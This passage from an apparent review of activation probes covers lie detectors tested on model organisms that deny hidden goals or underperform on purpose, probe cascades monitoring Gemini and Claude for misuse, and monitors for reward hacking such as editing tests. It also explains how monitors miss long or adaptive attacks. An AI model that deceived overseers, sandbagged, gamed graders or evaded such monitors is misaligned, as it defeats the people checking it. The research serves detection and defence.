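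The thresholds, set on ordinary instructions, also contributed. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The did-you-lie probe came close. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. It scored lies higher than honest replies fairly often, but its threshold barely separated them.

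Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They think detectors could more plausibly serve as one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is still useful.

### Training on many more falsehoods

A few months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on the same kind of test. They trained larger probes on far more data, an approach developed at the research organisation FAR.AI. The FIBS dataset, short for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings", contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and in half of them the last reply contains a knowing falsehood.

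To label so many, they relied almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, which contradict a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript. For example, an assistant might misreport the output of a tool. The label for such a falsehood doesn't depend on which model is reading the transcript. An introspective falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, can be recognised only by someone who knows what the particular model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to know whether probes trained on contextual falsehoods would detect introspective ones.

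About three-quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after a truthful answer and false after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. A probe therefore has to combine the truthfulness of the earlier answer with the final "Yes" or "No", since neither alone determines whether the final reply is true. The set also balances transcript length and the number of messages between honest and deceptive cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

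They trained four kinds of probe. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes at six layers. The largest, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from all six layers and every token in the last exchange, and it does not correspond to a concept direction. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes together.

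For the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used Cooney and colleagues' seven model organisms built on Qwen 3.6 and trained an eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. In one comparison, two organisms denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lies from the honest denials. The axial probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials as lies.

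That was close to the best case. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the reasoning and asked "Did you respond truthfully?" The last column gives the share of lies the axial probe caught at a false positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught by the probe |
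|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

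The self-report column compares the probabilities that the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when it is asked whether it was truthful, without using a probe. Its median AUROC is 0.91, the same as the probe's. So although the organisms denied their goals, their answer probabilities revealed their lying about as well as their activations did. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie often do little to conceal it, which makes simple questioning look more effective than it would on a model that concealed its lying better.

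The Bird Labs organism also shows that a lie detector's results can depend on the system prompt. Training gave the organism its goal only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users it behaved like the original model, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials. That low rate is correct if the model has no hidden goal in that setting, but an auditor who posed only as a free user would have learned nothing about the goal.

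Two more tests used models that nobody had trained to lie. In one, Hollinsworth and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that the answer key had a different answer. If the model followed the hint, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe almost perfectly separated false replies from true ones in Qwen 3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The other test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

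On two benchmarks of agents secretly pursuing a side task, the strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the did-you-lie probe, keeping the written reasoning in the transcript. On Cooney and colleagues' seven kinds of organism, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the did-you-lie probe had 0.75.

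Probe size explains some of the gap. Linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading a single layer, had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. Size explains 0.09 of the 0.19 gap if the larger probe is compared with the best layer, and all of it if compared with the worst. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the best layer using the test results, which inflates its score. Size also mattered much less when the reasoning was removed. The average of six linear probes then had a median AUROC of 0.90, against 0.91 for the axial probe. Combining several layers may therefore help more than adding parameters, though the two comparisons used different inputs.

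The training data probably explain much of the rest. The did-you-lie probe learned from conversations about which country a city is in, while FIBS covers far more kinds of falsehood. On one of the agent benchmarks, the FIBS probes kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts. On the hidden-goal test, however, Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the data from other differences. They used only the Qwen 3.6 organisms, whose gender beliefs had carried over better to new situations, while Cooney and colleagues averaged over both versions. For honest examples, Cooney and colleagues asked the gender organisms about things like the user's age, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of the other organisms' goals.

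The conflict between the two studies looks smaller when each probe is scored at a single threshold. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a false positive rate of about 2%, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. The did-you-lie probe had 0.65. The comparison is rough, and it favours the axial probe in one respect, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same organism's honest answers. Even so, they describe the earlier probes as "ineffective" and their own as "highly effective", which suggests a wider gap than these figures show.

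The axial probe's AUROC on the maths organism was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the transcript first showed the organism answering a maths question in its usual way. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without this example, the organism may not believe that it underperforms. The organism tends to write in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform, which isn't quite the same as knowing that it does. A second method, in which another model answers questions about the activations, also performed worst on this organism.

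If they are right, some of the "lies" in both studies were not lies, and a perfect detector would not flag them. But part of the rise has a simpler explanation. A transcript that contains the bad maths answer also contains evidence against the denial, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. It also becomes hard to show that any detector has failed if its failure can count as evidence that the model had no belief to detect.

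### One detector or several

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of falsehood, but Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* for matching the probe to the particular deception someone is worried about. They trained 2,000 probes in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely a study varies each factor, and Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of prompts but tried only three layers on Gemma.

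On ten deception datasets, probes trained with the standard prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Using the pair of prompts that did best on separate validation examples raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from 23 written around particular forms of deception, raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs by their scores on the test data, so 0.797 is an upper limit, and anyone using such a probe would have to know in advance what kind of deception to expect. The largest gain came on a part of MASK in which models deny facts they know, where the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and one trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

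The activations often contain the information that a badly chosen probe misses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested probes for detecting deliberate underperformance by Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of only 0.606. A probe trained on examples of underperformance reached 0.869 using just the 100 main axes of variation in the role-playing activations. When Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing again but restricted it to 14 of those axes, selected for how well they transferred, it scored 0.832. The role-playing examples could therefore be used to train a useful probe, but the ordinarily trained probe had relied on features particular to those scenarios.

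Selecting the 14 axes required labelled examples of underperformance, which the method is meant to do without. When a language model instead chose axes from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the score rose only to 0.662. The same method worked much better on a model lying about insider trading, raising the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found their axes by having small Llama models play characters such as spin doctors and whistleblowers. Probes restricted to three of these axes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

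None of these three studies of transfer used model organisms whose beliefs had been checked. The evidence for separate detectors therefore comes from small linear probes and from datasets whose labels Smith and colleagues question. FIBS suggests that a broader training set may reduce the need for separate detectors.

### From ranking to flagging

Long tasks make it harder to turn a lie detector's good ranking into usable alarms. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks, such as returning purchases and sending email, with obstacles or pressures that made an honest report less attractive. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another created a text file with the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

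Zhang and colleagues label a report as deceptive if it misleads the user about something the agent had already observed or done. A language model makes this judgment by comparing the report with the record of the run up to that point. An agent that fails and says so is not labelled deceptive. This definition avoids guessing at intentions, but it means the labels describe behaviour rather than belief. The probes used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. They could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but had no access to beliefs the original agent didn't write down.

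Zhang and colleagues score each run by its highest-scoring token. The runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest agent has many chances to produce one high-scoring token. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging these honest runs could miss many deceptive ones.

Even for a single short reply, a good ranking can leave many lies uncaught. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

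$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - z\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is 2.05 for a false positive rate of 2%. The axial probe's median AUROC of 0.91 on hidden goals then predicts a true positive rate of 44%, close to the median of 40% that Hollinsworth and colleagues found.

A threshold may also fail to carry over to a new kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 5% of honest transcripts held out from FIBS, then applied them to the politically sensitive questions. On Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the linear probes caught only 17% of the deceptive answers, although a slightly different score from the same probes had ranked the answers almost perfectly. The axial probe caught all of the deceptive answers with no false alarms. On the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters,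 the axial probe's threshold flagged most of the honest answers as well.

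## Evidence from monitors built for deployed models and training runs

A badly placed probe threshold does more harm on a deployed model than in a study, because it blocks ordinary users or lets attacks through. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published results for probes they developed for their own products, Gemini and Claude. These probes are meant to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Labels for misuse are easier to get than labels for lying, because people can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful, without knowing what the model believes.

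### Why probes are cheap

A probe reuses the activations a model already computes to answer a user, so it adds little more than a dot product per token. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation each requires for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

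The monitor scores each token, combines the scores into one, and compares that with a threshold. It then lets the conversation continue, blocks it, or sends it to a more expensive reviewer, which may be another language model or a person. A monitor that reads only the user's prompt can act before the model writes anything. One that also reads the response can update its score with each new token and stop the model partway through. Unlike steering or ablation, neither kind of monitor changes the activations.

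### Rare harms and second reviewers

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe detects 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so blocking every flagged conversation would be a bad policy. But the probe reduces the number of conversations a reviewer needs to read from a million to 10,089.

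Now suppose the reviewer is a language model that catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of its flags are correct. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate:

$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 0.81$$

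This assumes the reviewer is as accurate on conversations the probe flags as on others. The probe's false alarms are likely to be conversations that look harmful, such as a student's questions about computer security, and these may mislead the reviewer too. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of these false alarms instead of 1%, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

The reviewer also can't recover the 10 harmful conversations that the probe let through. A lower threshold for the probe would let through fewer, at the price of more reviewing and more false flags. These are the results for a million conversations:

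| System | Conversations reviewed | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone (90% detection, 1% false positives) | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same probe, then reviewer | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Same probe, then reviewer misled by 20% of the false alarms | 10,089 | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Probe with a lower threshold (99%, 5.5%), then reviewer | 55,094 | 89 | 550 | 14% |

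### Combining the scores of many tokens

Averaging, the obvious way to turn token scores into one score, fails on long inputs. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 3 and every other token a score of −1, and flags prompts whose average is above 0. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens has an average of 1, so the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens has an average of −0.9996, so the probe doesn't flag it.

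Taking the highest token score instead gives 3 for both prompts. But it also makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, as with long agent runs. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off the monitor 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of prompts about biological weapons, proposes a compromise. The probe keeps a moving average of the token scores $s_t$,

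$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

and uses the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the average starts at 0, a single token with a score of 1 raises it only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 therefore ignores the stray token but catches the run. This probe performed better than a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, but not as well as one 9% of its size. A probe that used the plain average did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, at 0.6%.

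Other probes learn which tokens matter. An attention probe gives token $j$ a weight that depends on its activation, and computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

where $v$ is a direction for scoring tokens and $q$ is a direction for weighting them. In the simplest version $y_j$ is the token's activation. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activation through a small neural network and use several pairs of $q$ and $v$, so their probes no longer correspond to a single concept direction.

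Harmful tokens can have little effect on the weighted average in a long prompt, even if each has a large weight. If each harmful token in the earlier example counts 148 times as much as any other token, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one. To address this, Kramár and colleagues compute the weighted average separately within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keep the highest.

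Researchers trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short prompts. To test the probes on long inputs, they surrounded requests with code from whole software projects. The harmless prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
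| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the maximums of 20 learned scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging methods missed most long attacks, and the method with 20 maximums flagged most of the harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoided both failures, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but the activations were too large for the chips' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs generated by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The two designs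 they examined also took maximums.

The results in the two linear rows are probably worse than a linear probe can achieve. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an earlier study's logistic regression reached 0.944. Better training might reduce the moving-average probe's false alarms, but it wouldn't stop a long prompt from diluting an average.

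Averaging works better when the concept is spread over the whole conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Plain averages and attention probes were among the best methods, while probes on the last token consistently did badly. Taking the maximum came close on one medical dataset, perhaps because a few words there were enough to reveal the stakes.

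### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of which contained natural rather than synthetic text. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither could serve as the only monitor if false alarms affected users directly.

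The errors suggest that the probe relied partly on particular words. It classified a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical-sounding language pushed it towards a low-stakes classification, as in a request that advocated "responsible money laundering". Some of this reliance on wording may come from GPT-4o, which wrote the training examples and labelled both the training and the test data. The researchers had removed examples that a word-count classifier could label too easily, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

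Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will run can help a lot. Adding as few as 32 improved the probes noticeably, and with more, the probes outperformed the best language model. The language models were given no such examples, so the comparison isn't fair, but the results suggest that a probe can be adapted to its setting with few examples.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two methods. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as using it on all of them. This selection rule suits their test data because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, those nearest the median would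 be ordinary harmless ones, and the language model would receive few of the doubtful cases.

### The cascade for Gemini

A cascade sends only some cases to a classifier that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues' cascade starts with a probe that has two thresholds. The monitor allows a prompt if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, Gemini classifies the prompt. The researchers chose both thresholds on validation data to get the best trade-off between compute and error.

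Kramár and colleagues compared systems using a weighted average of the error rates on all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as either model. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

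A combination of two monitors can beat the better of the two because they make different mistakes. For example, if Flash would wrongly flag some prompts that the probe scores as clearly harmless, the cascade avoids those errors by never sending those prompts to Flash. However, the confidence intervals of most of the systems overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the low cost than for the improvement in accuracy.

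Cybersecurity is also hard to monitor because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. However, the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. The probe's training data included only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

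Google has since deployed probes informed by these findings in public versions of Gemini. The study covers only probes that read the user's input.

### The cascade for Claude

Anthropic's system grew out of separate classifiers that it had trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study had estimated that using a probe to screen prompts for the most expensive classifier could cut the cost of classification by more than a factor of 10. The cost per harmless prompt is

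$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f\,C_{\text{reviewer}}$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, the reviewer costs as much as the main model, and $f$ is 5%, the total is 5.1%.

The 2026 system monitors responses as well, which creates a problem for training. The labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score from the first token of every exchange labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, to get $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

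$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

For example, if the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. The probe is then hardly penalized for giving the harmless beginning a low score, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the part with the highest score, which discourages false alarms. The probe performed worse without the averaging, without the weights, or when it read only some of the layers.

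On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Combining the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than using either alone. The probe ranked the exchanges less like the Haiku classifier than another text classifier did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. This suggests that the activations provide information that a second text classifier doesn't.

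In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision to refuse depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what share of the refused exchanges were really harmful.

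The new system uses about 3.5% of the compute that the first-generation classifiers used, or less than 1% of the compute needed to run the model. It uses about one-fortieth as much as an intermediate version in which a Haiku classifier read every exchange. A cascade of two ordinary classifiers, together with newer models and better engineering, first cut that version's compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the screening classifier with a probe then cut it by a further factor of about 8.

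Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious weakness, but no single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This result is better than Google's, but the tasks are different. Programmers often ask about software vulnerabilities, while few ordinary users need anything resembling instructions for a weapon of mass destruction.

### Asking the model instead of reading its activations

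In October 2026, Anthropic described a different way to reuse a model's earlier computation. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. Because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both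 systems missed.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026). By its account, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the cost of running the model and works far better on larger models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of the harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, Claude still caught 80% to 90% of the fraudulent conversations, whereas a probe would normally need examples of each kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

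One drawback is that the assessment comes only after the response. The monitor also seems to be a poor way to block attackers in real time. In tests reported by 凤凰网, real-time blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic instead runs the monitor in the background and groups its flags by account each night.

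Grouping flags by account reduces false alarms caused by random errors. If false flags were independent and occurred in 1% of conversations, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have about a one in 700,000 chance of receiving five or more. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach five. In practice, false flags aren't independent. Someone who works in computer security, for example, will ask many questions that look suspicious, and grouping doesn't remove such systematic errors.

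Self-assessment also depends on the model reporting honestly. That is a reasonable assumption when the user is misbehaving, but a weaker one when the monitor is meant to detect misconduct by the model. Even then, asking the model can help, as it did with Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms.

### Reward hacking

During training, the concern is the model's own conduct. A model trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward when a program or another model judges that it has completed a task. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by deleting a test that the model's code fails. If training rewards this, the model learns to do it more often.

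Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents a probe for reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers computed the probe's direction as a difference in means from simple, artificial examples of code. To check what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest along it. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that appeared to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but hid the information it needed in an almost invisible pattern.

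These passages are quite different from the artificial code, so the direction doesn't depend only on features of the examples used to compute it. But looking at the highest-scoring passages doesn't show which harmless ones score high enough to cross a threshold, or whether the model uses the direction when it cheats. This evidence shows that something like the concept of gaming a measure can be read from the activations, but it doesn't establish that models "know" they are reward hacking.

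Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. Its examples include copying a memorised solution, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. These cover a broad range of behaviour, some of it much less serious than tampering with a test. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning. Such cases are the best argument for reading activations, since models' written reasoning can omit their intentions.

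When reward hacking is this common, false alarms matter much less than they do for misuse. If half of 1,000 attempts involve hacking, a probe with 90% detection and 1% false positives flags 450 attempts correctly and 5 incorrectly, so about 99% of its flags are right. Developers could then use the flags to pause a training run or find tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire suggests both uses but is still studying how well they reduce hacking.

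Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied a narrower kind of reward hacking, in which a coding agent gets around the grader, for example by altering tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. Their prompts told the model either to make the tests pass by any means or that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With a neutral prompt, the model took such shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. At that rate, the same hypothetical probe would flag about 8 of the 9 shortcuts in 1,000 attempts and wrongly flag 10 honest solutions.

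They labelled an attempted shortcut as a shortcut even if it failed. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, and labels based only on success would train the monitor to treat that behaviour as honest. They also compared honest attempts and shortcuts on the same problem, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising which problems are easy to exploit. Their best monitor had a mean AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds. It was more accurate than probes that read the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully, and faster because those probes need another pass through the model.

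However, the best monitor also uses 22 features of the finished files, some of which describe the program's structure. In the version of the task where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved changing them, which software can detect without activations. So the 0.997 doesn't measure how much the activations contribute. Their distinct advantage is that a monitor using only activations can raise an alarm while the agent is still writing.

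Jiang and colleagues then used monitor scores to penalise shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Without an effective penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed were shortcuts, and strong penalties reduced this to between 1% and 5%. Training against a monitor may reward a model for evading the monitor instead of for being honest. Here the monitor remained accurate as the model changed, and the model kept producing correct solutions. But the experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model that wrote at most 600 tokens per turn, so a larger model with longer training might still learn to cheat without raising the monitor's score.

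## Suppressing behaviour by changing activations

The monitors in the previous section leave activations unchanged, so another part of the system has to block a harmful reply. Developers can instead change the activations so that the model doesn't write one. They can do this each time the model runs, or train the model so that its weights make the change.

Adding the same steering vector to every response is the simplest option, but it also affects harmless requests. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) moved every activation in eight open chat models to the same point along a refusal direction, roughly where the models clearly refuse. The average probability of refusing an ordinary instruction rose from at most 3% to between 47% and 100%, depending on the model.

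### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch to the steering formula:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a refusal direction, and $f(h)$ is 1 if the prompt meets a condition and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, they use a second direction $c$, fitted to the kind of prompt they want the model to refuse. They project the activation onto $c$ and take the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection, which works out as

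$$\frac{|c \cdot h|}{\|c\|\,\|h\|}$$

The switch is therefore almost a linear probe, except that it ignores the activation's length and treats pointing along $c$ the same as pointing against it. (In practice they also apply a nonlinear function to the projection, which changes the values somewhat.)

To find $c$, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched each with an ordinary instruction, and took the main axis of variation in the activations. A search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model based on Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. They tested the rules on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new ordinary instructions:

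| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Ordinary instructions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

The last column probably understates the side effects. Tsatsos's probes separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions far better than from harmless prompts that sound harmful. A switch that relied on the same cues would make the model refuse many harmless questions like "How can I kill a Python process?"

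Developers can combine conditions into rules, such as refusing if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed rules worked better for subjects whose prompts differed more in meaning from prompts on other subjects.

### Limiting movement along a direction

Both of these methods add a fixed amount to an activation, however far along the direction it already is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) change only activations that fall outside a chosen range along the direction. They wanted to keep chat models acting as helpful assistants, because the models sometimes slip into other characters that behave worse.

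Researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the mean of the role averages to the average activation when the model answers as itself. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

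Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although the limit they use is a minimum:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the limit. Suppose that $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\tau = 4$. The activation (3, 1) has a component of 3 along the axis, so the formula adds $v$ once and gives (3.8, 1.6), which has a component of 4. The activation (5, 2) already has a component of 5.2, so it stays the same.

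The limit was the 25th percentile of the components in the role-playing and default responses. This is close to the average for the default Assistant, so capping presumably also changes many ordinary responses a little. Lu and colleagues capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall.

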